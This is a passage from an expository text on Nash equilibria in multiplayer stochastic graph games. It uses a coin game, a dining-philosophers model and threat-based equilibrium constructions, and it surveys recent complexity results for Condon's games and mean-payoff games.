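| Player 1 draws "to s" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

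Nash's theorem applies directly to such a table. One equilibrium is $p = q = 1$. In the other equilibria, player 1 stops and player 2 would go to t with probability $q \le \tfrac23$, since continuing would give player 1 a payoff of only $\tfrac32 q$. With fresh draws, stopping was an equilibrium only at $q = 0$.

Gurvich and Naumova call a game play-once if each player owns exactly one vertex. They conclude that, under the a priori reading, every such game with a fixed starting vertex has a Nash equilibrium. The argument fails when a player owns more than one vertex. A player with two vertices and two edges at each has four positional strategies, so a lottery over them has three free probabilities. Separate draws at the two vertices have only two, and cannot express a plan such as "left at both or right at both, with equal chances". Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in lotteries over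 positional strategies, but separate draws may not be able to reproduce those lotteries. For suitable payoffs, the three-player game that Boros and colleagues found in 2016 has no equilibrium in separate draws under either reading, although only one player owns two vertices and the others own one each.

Under the a priori reading, a player can also lack a single strategy that is a best response from every starting vertex. Gurvich and Naumova show this with a one-player game that has the same structure as the game with the coin when player 2 always goes to t. If play starts at a, "to c" is player 1's better choice, with an average payoff of 1.5 compared with 1 for stopping. If play starts at c, the token reaches t half the time whatever player 1 does. In the other half, c leads to a, where "to c" traps the token in a cycle. Choosing "to s" is now better, since it gives an average of $\tfrac12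 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2$, compared with 1.5 for "to c". With fresh draws, going to c is best from both vertices and gives 3.

As a result, adding a chance node at the start no longer yields uniform equilibria. Even play-once games can lack a uniform equilibrium under the a priori reading, and the paper gives two- and three-player examples.

Computation is also harder with one draw. With fresh draws, the probability of each ending comes from a system of linear equations, as above. With one draw, the obvious method adds up the probabilities of all the separate plays, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Gurvich and Naumova conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. They also accept that fresh draws have more practical applications. According to the 2016 paper, it is hard to find a situation that the a priori reading would model naturally.

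Its main advantage, guaranteed equilibria in play-once games, now matters less. Boros, Gurvich and Makino proved in *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games* (2025) that every play-once game without chance nodes has a Nash equilibrium in positional strategies. The 2016 paper had left this open except when every player ranks endless play last. When no player randomises and there are no chance nodes, the two readings produce the same play, so the theorem gives an equilibrium under fresh draws without using Nash's theorem. The theorem does not cover the game with the coin, because that game has a chance node at c.

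From here on, players and chance nodes make a fresh draw at every visit.

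## Philosophers sharing chopsticks: writing an interaction as a graph

The coin game came with its graph already drawn, but people who apply the model usually start with a description of a situation and have to build the graph themselves. Ummels works through an example based on the dining philosophers problem, which Dijkstra used in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971) to show what can go wrong when computer programs share resources.

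In Dijkstra's version, five philosophers alternate between thinking and eating. Their spaghetti takes two forks to eat, and each philosopher shares one fork with each neighbour, so two neighbours cannot eat at the same time. If all five get hungry at once, and each picks up the left fork and then waits for the right one, nobody ever eats.

Ummels uses chopsticks and makes the problem harder. There are $n+1$ philosophers and $n+1$ chopsticks at a round table, and one chopstick, chosen uniformly at random, disappears before play begins. The two philosophers beside the gap can each reach only one chopstick, so they will starve. The task is to find a protocol (a strategy for each philosopher) that gives everyone a good chance of survival and is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no philosopher can gain by breaking it alone.

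### What a vertex has to record

A vertex must record everything that affects which moves are possible from then on. In this game that means the following:

| Part of the vertex | Possible conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| each philosopher | thinking; holding the left chopstick and waiting for the right; holding the right and waiting for the left; eating; about to return the left; about to return the right | 6 |
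| each chopstick | available; missing; held by the philosopher on its left; held by the philosopher on its right | 4 |
| turn | the philosopher who moves next | $n+1$ |

Two philosophers may each hold one chopstick but have different moves. One who is waiting for a second chopstick can do nothing, put the first one back, or take the other if it is free. One who has just finished eating can only put the chopstick back.

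The last entry settles who owns the vertex. If it is philosopher 3's turn, the vertex belongs to player 3.

Ummels builds the graph by combining small diagrams, one for each philosopher, each chopstick and the turn-taking mechanism, instead of listing the edges one by one. An action can take place only when every diagram that contains it allows it. For example, philosopher 2 can take chopstick 3 only if philosopher 2 is ready to take it, chopstick 3 is available and it is philosopher 2's turn.

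With two philosophers the result is small enough to write down. Suppose chopstick 2 has disappeared. Only three situations can then arise:

| Who holds chopstick 1 | Philosopher 1's moves | Philosopher 2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | wait or take it | wait or take it |
| philosopher 1 | wait or put it back | wait |
| philosopher 2 | wait | wait or put it back |

Each situation gives two vertices, one for each philosopher's turn. The case in which chopstick 1 disappears is the mirror image, so the game has 12 player vertices. Nobody eats at any of them, because eating takes two chopsticks.

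### Where chance enters, and what pays

The initial vertex is a chance node that removes one of the chopsticks. After that, every move leads to another chance node, which picks the next philosopher to move with equal probabilities and may pick the same one again. The two equilibria below do not depend on the exact probabilities of these later draws, as long as every philosopher has a fixed positive chance of moving next.

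The graph has no terminals, since the owner of a vertex can always either wait or put a chopstick back. Every play is infinite, so the payoff has to depend on a condition on infinite plays. A philosopher who both thinks and eats infinitely often survives and gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise the payoff is 0. The expected payoff is the probability of survival.

A philosopher survives by eating again and again, so no finite history can confirm survival. Even a philosopher who has eaten a thousand times may never eat again. Nor is survival ruled out for a philosopher who has not yet eaten but has both chopsticks within reach. A reward at a terminal cannot express "eats again and again", though it could express "eats at least ten times" if the vertices also recorded the number of meals.

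The condition can be simplified to a single Büchi objective. A philosopher gets from eating back to thinking only by returning the chopsticks one at a time, so a philosopher survives exactly when they are infinitely often about to return a chopstick. The only exceptions are plays in which a philosopher eventually stops getting turns, which have probability 0.

Both halves of the condition are needed. A philosopher who holds two chopsticks forever keeps eating but never thinks again, and so does not survive. The same behaviour would earn the highest possible payoff under a mean-payoff rule that gave 1 for each vertex at which the philosopher eats.

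### How fast the graph grows

With five philosophers, the table of conditions allows up to $6^5 \times 4^5 \times 5 = 39{,}813{,}120$ player vertices. The token can reach only 6,025 of them.

Most of the difference comes from recording the same facts twice. What the philosophers hold determines the condition of every chopstick except the missing one. That leaves $6^5 = 7{,}776$ combinations of philosophers' conditions for each missing chopstick and each turn. Only 241 of these can occur, because two neighbours cannot hold the same chopstick and the philosophers beside the missing chopstick cannot eat. Multiplying 241 by the five choices of missing chopstick and the five choices of turn gives 6,025.

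| Philosophers | Combinations in the table of conditions | Reachable player vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,152 | 12 |
| 3 | 41,472 | 117 |
| 5 | 39,813,120 | 6,025 |
| 10 | about $6.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 35,544,800 |

Leaving out the unreachable vertices makes the graph much smaller, but it still grows exponentially. In large games, each extra philosopher multiplies the number of reachable player vertices by a little over four.

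In results about computing time, "polynomial time" normally means polynomial in the size of the graph. The description of the situation grows only in proportion to the number of philosophers, so a method that is fast by this measure may still take time exponential in the number of philosophers. Even a positional strategy is long when written out in full. With five philosophers, each player owns 1,205 reachable vertices and needs a choice at every one.

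Sometimes a program can avoid listing the vertices. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for the model-checking program PRISM, covers a related model in which each philosopher can be in one of twelve conditions and no chopstick is missing. The model has 956 positions for three philosophers, 93,068 for five and about 8.7 billion for ten. For thirty there are about $6.45 \times 10^{29}$, but the program stores them as a decision diagram, a compressed representation with about 131,000 nodes. Building the diagram took 45 minutes. It then took about five seconds to check that whenever someone is hungry, someone eventually eats. *Hierarchical compression for model-checking CSP* (Roscoe, Gardiner and colleagues, 1995) checks for deadlock, the state in which everyone is stuck, with as many as $10^{20}$ philosophers. Such checks take the protocol as given, whereas finding an equilibrium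 also means finding the strategies.

### A greedy equilibrium and an orderly one

Ummels describes two very different equilibria of the game with three or more philosophers. In the greedy one, every philosopher takes the left chopstick as soon as possible, then the right one, and never puts either down. A philosopher who gets both eats forever, and the others wait forever. No philosopher both thinks and eats infinitely often, so each survives with probability 0.

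Yet no philosopher can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose one of five philosophers returns the chopsticks after each meal. Once the right chopstick is back on the table, there is a 1/5 chance that the neighbour on that side moves next, takes it and never returns it. Each completed meal therefore has at least a 1/5 chance of being the last. The probability of completing more than $k$ meals is at most $(4/5)^k$, which is about 1% for $k = 20$ and tends to 0 as $k$ grows, so the deviating philosopher still survives with probability 0.

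In the orderly equilibrium, a philosopher starts to pick up chopsticks only if both are there and nobody else is holding one. After eating, the philosopher puts both back. Everyone with two chopsticks within reach then survives with probability 1. Since a philosopher lacks a chopstick with probability $2/(n+1)$, each survives with probability

$$1 - \frac{2}{n+1},$$

which is 3/5 for five philosophers. Nobody can improve on this, because a philosopher who lacks a chopstick starves under any strategy. All the players get the highest payoff the game can give them, and they do so with positional strategies.

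The payoff doesn't depend on how long the philosophers wait. When five philosophers return their chopsticks promptly, there is one meal about every 17 turns on average, measured between moments when all the chopsticks are down. Three of them share the meals equally, so each of the three eats about once every 50 turns. The payoff would be the same under a protocol where each ate once every million turns.

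The orderly equilibrium also depends on the goodwill of philosophers who would lose nothing by blocking the others. A philosopher who lacks one chopstick could pick up the other and never put it down, and everyone else would see it being held and wait forever. If one of the five plans to do this whenever they lack a chopstick, their own probability of survival stays at 3/5, but the probability falls from 3/5 to 2/5 for each of their two neighbours and to 1/5 for each of the other two philosophers.

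A Nash equilibrium does not rule this out, because it only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone. Ummels mentions two stricter conditions from other researchers. In a secure equilibrium, a player can lower someone else's payoff only by lowering their own. A robust equilibrium can require that no deviation by a given number of players harms the rest. The orderly strategies meet neither condition, even if only one player deviates. A better protocol could limit the damage but not prevent it, since a philosopher beside the gap can always keep a chopstick that the neighbour on the other side needs.

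### Asking for an equilibrium with given payoffs

A method that is only required to find some equilibrium may return the greedy one. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) point out in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* that a published algorithm by Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues may produce an equilibrium in which all players lose with probability 1, even when the game has others in which all players win with probability 1.

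The problem does not arise when two players have exactly opposite interests, because all equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs. With more players, or with interests that partly agree, one has to specify which payoffs are acceptable. Ummels and Wojtczak ask whether a given game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff lies between a lower and an upper limit set for that player.

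For the five philosophers, a payoff demand of 3/5 for each player excludes the greedy equilibrium and allows the orderly one. If the demand for any philosopher is more than 3/5, no equilibrium meets the demands. This case is easy, but in general finding an equilibrium that meets payoff demands can be far harder than finding an arbitrary one.

### What the description leaves open

The story leaves open whether the philosophers act one at a time or simultaneously. If they act simultaneously, two neighbours can reach for the same chopstick, so the model needs a rule for who gets it. Van Rooyen (2023) takes this approach in *Nash equilibria in generalised dining philosophers games* and looks for equilibria in which every philosopher has a prescribed action at each position. Random turns avoid the conflict because one neighbour acts first.

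They also keep the order of moves from favouring or harming anyone. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, are much more cautious and let a hostile scheduler choose who moves next based on everything that has happened so far, including past coin tosses. The scheduler only has to give every philosopher infinitely many turns.

The orderly protocol fails against such a scheduler, because the scheduler can choose one philosopher and make sure that their turns come only when somebody else is holding a chopstick. Eating in a fixed order around the table, skipping anyone who lacks a chopstick, would still work. But the philosophers would have to remember who ate last, so their strategies would no longer be positional. One could include an unpredictable scheduler in the graph by replacing the chance nodes that pick turns with vertices of an extra player. Ummels suggests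 a similar extension, in which the ordinary players' strategies must form an equilibrium whatever the extra player does.

Perfect information is another choice. The orderly rule requires each philosopher to see whether anyone at the table is holding a chopstick. Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers can check only the two chopsticks next to them and cannot talk to each other. Lehmann and Rabin prove that if such philosophers are identical, start in the same condition and never randomise, no protocol can guarantee that anyone eats. In their proof, the scheduler lets the philosophers act one after another around the table. Each round that starts with all of them in the same condition also ends that way, so no philosopher ever gets ahead. This argument doesn't apply to the orderly rule, because as soon as one philosopher picks up a chopstick, all the others can see it and hold back.

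In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, each hungry philosopher tosses a coin to decide which chopstick to wait for first. If the other one is then taken, the philosopher puts the first back and tosses again. With probability 1, whenever someone is hungry, someone eventually eats, although a particular philosopher may still starve. But Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, found that Lehmann and Rabin's methods no longer work for arbitrary arrangements of philosophers and chopsticks.

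## A two-move game that shows how threats produce a Nash equilibrium

The usual fixed-point proof that an equilibrium exists fails for the game with the coin because the payoffs jump. Another proof covers every finite game in which payoffs depend only on the long run. In that proof, the players agree on a plan and threaten to punish the first player who departs from it. How strong the threat is depends on how low the others can push that player's payoff, so the proof starts with games between two opposed players.

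### The value of a vertex

In Condon's game, player 1 tries to reach a winning terminal and player 2 tries to prevent it. The value of a vertex $v$ is the highest probability of winning that player 1 can secure from $v$, whatever player 2 does:

$$\mathrm{val}(v) = \max_{\sigma}\, \min_{\tau}\ \Pr\nolimits_v^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{player 1 wins}),$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over player 1's strategies and $\tau$ over player 2's. Player 2 can hold player 1 to exactly this number, so taking the minimum and maximum in the opposite order gives the same result.

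The values satisfy one equation for each vertex. A winning terminal has $x_v = 1$ and a losing one has $x_v = 0$. At the other vertices,

$$x_v = \begin{cases} \max_{w \in N^+(v)} x_w & \text{if player 1 owns } v,\\ \min_{w \in N^+(v)} x_w & \text{if player 2 owns } v,\\ \sum_{w \in N^+(v)} p_v(w)\, x_w & \text{if } v \text{ is a chance node.}\end{cases}$$

Here is an example with three vertices besides the terminals:

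| Vertex | Who picks the next edge | Where the edges lead |
|---|---|---|
| a | player 1 | b or c |
| b | player 2 | a or d |
| c | chance | a win for player 1, a loss, or a, with probability 1/3 each |

Terminal d is worth 1/4 to player 1, which is shorthand for a further draw that player 1 wins with probability 1/4. The equations are

$$x_a = \max(x_b, x_c), \qquad x_b = \min(x_a, \tfrac14), \qquad x_c = \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 x_a.$$

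Since $x_b$ is at most 1/4 and $x_c$ is at least 1/3, player 1 prefers c. Then $x_a = \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 x_a$, so $x_a = x_c = 1/2$ and $x_b = 1/4$.

The value of a is 1/2, because each player has a strategy that guarantees it. If player 1 always moves to c, each trip ends in a win, a loss or a return with equal probability, so player 1 wins with probability 1/2 whatever player 2 does. If player 2 always moves from b to d, player 1 can get 1/4 by going to b or 1/2 by going to c, so player 1 gets at most 1/2. Both strategies are positional. In every finite game of this kind, each player has a positional strategy that is optimal from every starting vertex, which Ummels and Wojtczak trace to Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg. The same holds for long-run averages, by Gillette's theorem, which Liggett and Lippman repaired.

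The equations can have more than one solution. If d is worth 3/4 instead of 1/4, player 2 does better to send the token back to a, and every $x_a$ from 1/2 to 3/4 solves the equations, with $x_b = x_a$. As in the game with the coin, the smallest solution gives the correct values, so a, b and c all have value 1/2. Player 1's two edges now lead to vertices of equal value, but if player 1 always chooses b, the token moves between a and b forever and player 1 never wins.

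Condon avoided this difficulty by working with stopping games, in which the token reaches a terminal with probability 1 whatever the players do. The equations then have exactly one solution. Adding a tiny chance of losing after each move turns any other game into a stopping game and barely changes the values.

### How hard values are to compute

If a vertex has value at least 1/2, a positional strategy for player 1 that guarantees this value proves it. Once that strategy is fixed, player 2 faces a Markov decision process, and linear programming quickly finds player 2's best response. If the value is below 1/2, a positional strategy for player 2 proves it in the same way. Deciding whether the value is at least 1/2 is therefore in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems with short proofs of "yes" and of "no". The problem is unlikely to be NP-complete, because that would make NP and coNP equal.

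For decades, nobody turned these short proofs into a fast algorithm. Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues report in *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth* that earlier randomised algorithms took subexponential time, while all known deterministic ones took exponential time in the worst case. As recently as July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* sharpened the bounds for randomised algorithms.

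That changed on October 5, 2026, when OpenAI released a deterministic quasipolynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games, which include Condon's. An unreleased OpenAI model produced it, according to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). For an input of length $L$, the algorithm takes $2^{O((\log(L+2))^2)}$ steps. This is roughly $L$ raised to a power proportional to $\log L$, so the power only doubles when $L$ grows from a thousand to a million. The algorithm finds the vertices whose value is at least 0. To test another threshold, one can subtract it from every reward, which lowers every value by the same amount. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026), from the same month, gives a quasipolynomial bound for Condon's games by a more general method that treats the values as a fixed point to approximate.

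A quasipolynomial algorithm is still slower than a polynomial one, as *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) pointed out in October. In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) proved that stochastic mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time if the number of chance nodes is fixed. With $k$ chance nodes and a graph of size $N$, the algorithm takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, however large the rewards are.

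Their method removes the chance nodes one at a time. It replaces a chance node with a terminal of unknown value $x$ and runs the algorithm for the smaller game, treating $x$ as a symbol. Whenever this run has to compare two quantities that depend on $x$, the algorithm runs again with a trial number in place of $x$ to determine which is larger. Removing each node therefore roughly squares the running time, so $2^k$ appears in the exponent.

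With $k = 0$, the result settles deterministic mean-payoff games, for which the October paper lacked a polynomial algorithm. It also settles deterministic parity games between two opposed players, since a known translation turns these into mean-payoff games in polynomial time. In 2011, Ummels and Wojtczak called that question a long-standing open problem.

Researchers already had algorithms for Condon's games that are fast when there are few chance nodes. When the number of chance nodes is unlimited, the best known algorithms take quasipolynomial time. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen showed in 2009 that a polynomial-time algorithm for Condon's games would also give one for stochastic games with discounted or long-run average payoffs. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) translates Condon's games in polynomial time into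 a standard optimisation question, whether a semidefinite program has a solution.

### One player against all the others

With many players, we can define a value for each of them by imagining that all the others join forces. In player $i$'s coalition game, player $i$ tries to maximise $u_i$, and a single opponent who owns everyone else's vertices tries to minimise it. Player $i$'s value at $v$ is

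$$\mathrm{val}_i(v) = \max_{\sigma_i}\, \min_{\sigma_{-i}}\ \mathbb{E}_v[u_i],$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of all the other players.

In the game with the coin, player 1 chooses at a between stopping at s, which pays (1, 0), and moving to the chance node c. From b, player 2 can move to t, which pays (3, 1), or back to a. The values are:

| Vertex | Player 1's value | Player 2's value |
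|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 can always secure 1 by stopping, and player 2 can keep player 1 from getting more by always returning the token from b. Player 2 can secure 1 at b by moving to t, but player 1 can hold player 2 to 0 at a by stopping. The chance node c leads to a or b with equal probability, so player 2's value there is 1/2.

The two columns come from different games, and the opponent in a coalition game ignores its own payoff. To limit player 1's payoff to 1, player 2 has to give up a payoff of 1 at t.

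In a Nash equilibrium, every player's expected payoff is at least their value, both at the start and after every history that the equilibrium produces with positive probability. Otherwise, a player could follow the equilibrium until their expected payoff falls below their value, then switch to a strategy that secures more.

### Turning a plan into an equilibrium

The converse is the central lemma of the existence proof. It concerns payoffs that depend only on the long run, meaning that adding or removing a finite stretch at the start of a play does not change its payoff. This holds for terminal rewards, which depend only on how the play ends, and for long-run averages and Büchi objectives, but not for discounted sums.

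Take a plan, meaning one strategy for each player, in which nobody randomises. Suppose that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{plan}}[u_i \mid h] \ \ge\ \mathrm{val}_i(v)$$

for every player $i$ and every history $h$ that the plan produces with positive probability, where $v$ is the last vertex of $h$. The lemma states that the game then has a Nash equilibrium, also without randomisation, in which play unfolds exactly as in the plan. The proof that Ummels and Wojtczak give goes as follows.

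1. For each player $i$, fix a punishment: strategies for all the other players that hold player $i$ to at most $\mathrm{val}_i(w)$ from every vertex $w$. Optimal play by the coalition in player $i$'s coalition game provides them, and it needs no randomisation.
2. Let everyone follow the plan until some player makes a different move. From then on, the others carry out the punishment for that player and ignore any later departures. If nobody departs, the play has the same probabilities as under the plan.
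3. Now let player $i$ alone switch to another strategy. It is enough to consider strategies without randomisation. On plays where the new strategy never departs from the plan, nothing changes.
4. On the other plays, there is a first departure. It comes after some history $h$ that ends at a vertex $v$ of player $i$, and it takes the token to a vertex $w$. Nobody had departed before, so $h$ has the same probability as under the plan.
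5. After the departure, player $i$ can expect at most $\mathrm{val}_i(w)$. The history $h$ makes no difference to this, because payoffs depend only on the long run.
6. Player $i$ owns $v$ and could move from there to $w$ in the coalition game too, so $\mathrm{val}_i(w) \le \mathrm{val}_i(v)$. By assumption, $\mathrm{val}_i(v)$ is no more than the plan would have paid.

Putting the last steps together gives

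$$\mathbb{E}[u_i \mid \text{departure from } v \text{ to } w \text{ after } h] \ \le\ \mathrm{val}_i(w) \ \le\ \mathrm{val}_i(v) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{plan}}[u_i \mid h].$$

Player $i$ gains nothing after any possible first departure, and therefore gains nothing on average.

The condition has to hold after every history because a chance event can give a player a reason to abandon a plan that was worth following at the start. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the plan gives player 1 a total payoff of 4 or 0, and that player 1 could secure 1 after either result. The plan's expected payoff is 2, which is more than player 1 could secure at the start, but player 1 would abandon the plan after losing the toss.

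Threats can create equilibria that stationary strategies cannot. In the game with the coin, every stationary equilibrium has payoffs (3, 1) or (1, 0). Under another plan, player 1 goes to c once and stops if the token comes back to a, while player 2 moves from b to t. Half the plays end at t and half at s, so the average payoffs are (2, 1/2). The plan meets the lemma's condition at every step. The condition is tightest when the token returns to a, where the plan's payoffs are (1, 0), exactly the players' values.

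The threats are simple. If player 1 goes to c a second time, player 2 will return the token from b every time. If player 2 returns the token instead of moving to t, player 1 will stop. With $n$ trips to c instead of one, the payoffs are

$$\left(3 - \frac{2}{2^n},\ 1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right),$$

so this small game has infinitely many equilibrium payoffs. For these equilibria the players need the history. Player 1 continues at a on one visit and stops there on another, and player 2's move at b depends on whether player 1 has broken the plan. A player 2 who cared only about payoff would not carry out this threat, but a Nash equilibrium allows that.

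Perfect information lets the players identify who deviated. Every vertex has a single owner, everyone sees each move, and the plan specifies exactly one edge. If the token moves along any other edge from a vertex, its owner has deviated. Chance nodes cause no confusion, because the plan allows for every random outcome.

If two players moved simultaneously and everyone saw only where the token went, it might be impossible to tell which of them had deviated from their plan. Randomised plans raise a similar difficulty even when one player moves at a time, because the other players can't see the random draw that selected a move.

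### A plan that no threat can save

To prove that an equilibrium always exists, we still need a plan that meets the lemma's condition. Ummels shows with a two-move game that it is not enough for every player to use a strategy that is optimal in their own coalition game, even though each player then gets at least their value at the start.

Player 1 moves first and can end the game with payoffs (0, 0) or pass to player 2. Player 2 then ends the game by choosing (1, 0) or (1, 1). The values are:

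| Vertex | Player 1's value | Player 2's value |
|---|---|---|
| player 1's vertex | 1 | 0 |
| player 2's vertex | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 secures 1 by passing. Player 2's value at the start is 0, because player 1 could end the game at once. Any strategy of player 2 secures 0, so even choosing (1, 0) is optimal from the start. If player 1 passes and player 2 chooses (1, 0), both players use optimal strategies and get exactly their values.

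Yet no Nash equilibrium has payoff (1, 0). In any equilibrium player 1 must get at least 1, so player 1 passes with probability 1. Player 2 then gets 1 by choosing (1, 1) and 0 by choosing (1, 0), so every equilibrium has payoff (1, 1). No threat could make player 2 choose (1, 0), because the game ends with player 2's move and nobody can punish it.

The lemma's condition holds at the start but fails after player 1 passes. At that point the plan gives player 2 a payoff of 0, while player 2's value has risen to 1.

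Krishnendu Chatterjee and co-authors overlooked this in the 2004 paper that first stated the existence theorem for stochastic games of this kind. They argued that one could add threats to any combination of optimal strategies and obtain a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs. The two-move game is a counterexample to that step, although the theorem is true.

Ummels and Wojtczak repaired the proof by requiring strategies that remain optimal after every history that can arise while the player follows them. In the two-move game, player 2 must then choose (1, 1). Such strategies exist in every finite game with two opposed players and a win-or-lose objective that depends only on the long run. This existence result is a separate theorem, but it is immediate if the game has positional strategies that are optimal from every vertex.

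When every player uses such a strategy, each gets at least their value after every history the plan can produce, because the strategy guarantees that much whatever the others do. The lemma then gives a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The argument also works for terminal rewards of either sign and for long-run averages, since positional optimal strategies exist for these too. *Perfect information stochastic games and related classes* had already proved the result for long-run averages in 1997.

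In the game with the coin, this recipe makes player 1 stop at a and player 2 plan to move from b to t. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because player 1 would gain by continuing. They become an equilibrium when player 2 threatens to return the token if player 1 continues. The payoffs are then (1, 0), although the game also has an equilibrium with payoffs (3, 1).

The theorem also covers the objective of reaching a target in the middle of a finite graph. This objective does not depend only on the long run, but it does in a larger graph whose vertices record whether the token has reached the target. In deterministic games, an equilibrium without randomisation exists even if the graph is infinite and the players have arbitrary Borel objectives.

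The proof also shows how to compute an equilibrium by finding the optimal strategies in each coalition game and combining them. Ummels concludes that, for parity objectives, finding a finite-memory equilibrium takes polynomial time if and only if computing the values of two-player games does. Computing those values reduces to computing the values of Condon's games, so the October 2026 algorithm can be used to find an equilibrium in quasipolynomial time.

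### The same idea in repeated games

Game theorists used threats of this kind in repeated games before anyone applied them to stochastic games. In a repeated game, the players face the same table of choices in every round. Take the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously cooperate or defect:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
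| Player 1 defects | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

If the players play only once, each does better to defect whatever the other does. If they play forever and care about their long-run average, both can cooperate and threaten to defect forever after the first defection. A player who defects gains an extra 2 in one round, which does not affect the average, and gets at most 1 per round afterwards, so defecting lowers the player's average from 3 to at most 1.

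The folk theorem generalises this example. For long-run averages, it states that a combination of payoffs is possible in a Nash equilibrium if it is an average of entries in the table and gives each player at least the lowest payoff that the others can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 1. The players could therefore also take turns defecting while the other cooperates, which would give each of them an average of 2.5.

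The lemma for graphs has the same structure but needs the stronger condition on histories. Every round of a repeated game begins in the same situation, so each player has a single value, and the others can always punish in the next round. On a graph, the value depends on where the token is, and some moves cannot be undone. Player 2's last move in the two-move game is one of these, and a repeated game has no equivalent.

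Punishment is also simpler on a graph because players move one at a time, so punishers don't need to randomise. They may have to in a repeated game with simultaneous moves, such as repeated matching pennies, where a punisher whose choices were predictable would lose every round.

### How much the players must remember

In equilibria built with threats, the players need enough memory to follow the plan, notice a deviation from it, and remember who deviated first. Ummels shows that in a finite deterministic game with $m$ players and parity objectives, memory with $(m+1)\cdot|V|$ possible values is enough, even for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The factor $m+1$ counts the $m$ possible deviators and the case in which nobody has deviated. With chance nodes, finite memory still suffices for some Nash equilibrium, but a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not exist.

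Players can need far more memory when an equilibrium must also meet a payoff requirement. Ummels and Wojtczak give a game with chance nodes and rewards only at terminal nodes. Player 1 wins with probability 1 in some equilibria of this game, but all of those equilibria require infinite memory.

Some games need no memory, such as play-once games without chance nodes, where each player owns one vertex. In *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) allow players to own any number of vertices but consider only win-or-lose objectives. They prove that a finite deterministic game has a stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium if each player wants to reach a set of vertices, to stay inside one, or to satisfy a parity objective with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, which includes Büchi objectives. Their algorithm finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time.

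The equilibrium may have to be random. In one of their examples, six players stand in a circle and pass the token to a neighbour. Players 1, 3 and 5 each want it to leave their own neighbourhood, which consists of the player and the two people beside them. Players 2, 4 and 6 each want it to stay in theirs forever. No positional strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every starting vertex, as two cases show:

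- Suppose players 1, 3 and 5 all pass in the same direction, so that 1 passes to 6, 3 to 2 and 5 to 4. Players 2, 4 and 6 then keep the token close by passing it straight back. But player 1 could win by passing to 2 instead, since 2 sends the token on to 3.
- Otherwise, two of them pass to the same person. Say that 1 and 3 pass to 2, and 5 passes to 6. Player 6 returns the token to 5. If player 4 passes to 3, player 5 could win by passing to 4. If player 4 passes to 5, the outcome depends on player 2. If 2 passes to 1, player 1 could win by passing to 6. If 2 passes to 3, player 3 could win by passing to 4.

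All the other arrangements differ from these only by rotation or reflection.

If every player tosses a fair coin to choose a neighbour, the difficulty disappears, and nobody has to remember deviations or make threats. The token visits every player with probability 1, so players 1, 3 and 5 win. Player 2 cannot prevent this by changing only their own strategy, because every time the token is at 1 or 3, it leaves player 2's neighbourhood with probability 1/2. The same is true for players 4 and 6.

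Randomisation cannot always replace memory. Alluwaym and colleagues show that a deterministic game may have no stationary Nash equilibrium if the parity objectives use the numbers 1, 2 and 3 instead. In games with chance nodes, a stationary equilibrium may not exist even when each player only wants to reach certain terminals.

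## Two players who take turns for ever in a coordination game

The folk theorem concerns games in which all the players choose simultaneously in every round. A graph in which each vertex has a single owner can represent repeated interaction only if the players take turns.

Suppose two players each stand at one of two places, A or B. They take turns for ever, starting with player 1, and on each turn the player whose turn it is either stays or moves to the other place. After every turn, each player gets a stage payoff of 2 if both stand at A, 1 if both stand at B, and 0 if they stand apart.

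A vertex only has to record who moves next and where the other player stands. The mover's own place doesn't matter, because the move replaces it. Four vertices are therefore enough:

| Vertex | Who moves | Where the other stands | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | player 1 | A | both get 2, token to 2A | both get 0, token to 2B |
| 1B | player 1 | B | both get 0, token to 2A | both get 1, token to 2B |
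| 2A | player 2 | A | both get 2, token to 1A | both get 0, token to 1B |
| 2B | player 2 | B | both get 0, token to 1A | both get 1, token to 1B |

Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, use the same device to write any two-player alternating game as a stochastic game, with the last mover's choice as the current position. With more players, a vertex has to record the latest choice of every player except the one about to move. If $m$ players move in a fixed order and each has $n$ places to choose from, the graph has $m \cdot n^{m-1}$ vertices, which is 80 for five players and two places.

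### Discounting as a chance of stopping

This graph has no terminals, so every play produces an infinite stream of stage payoffs. Economists usually turn such a stream into a single number by discounting, which means multiplying each later payoff by a discount factor $\gamma$ once per step. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, define the payoff as the expected value of

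$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_i(k),$$

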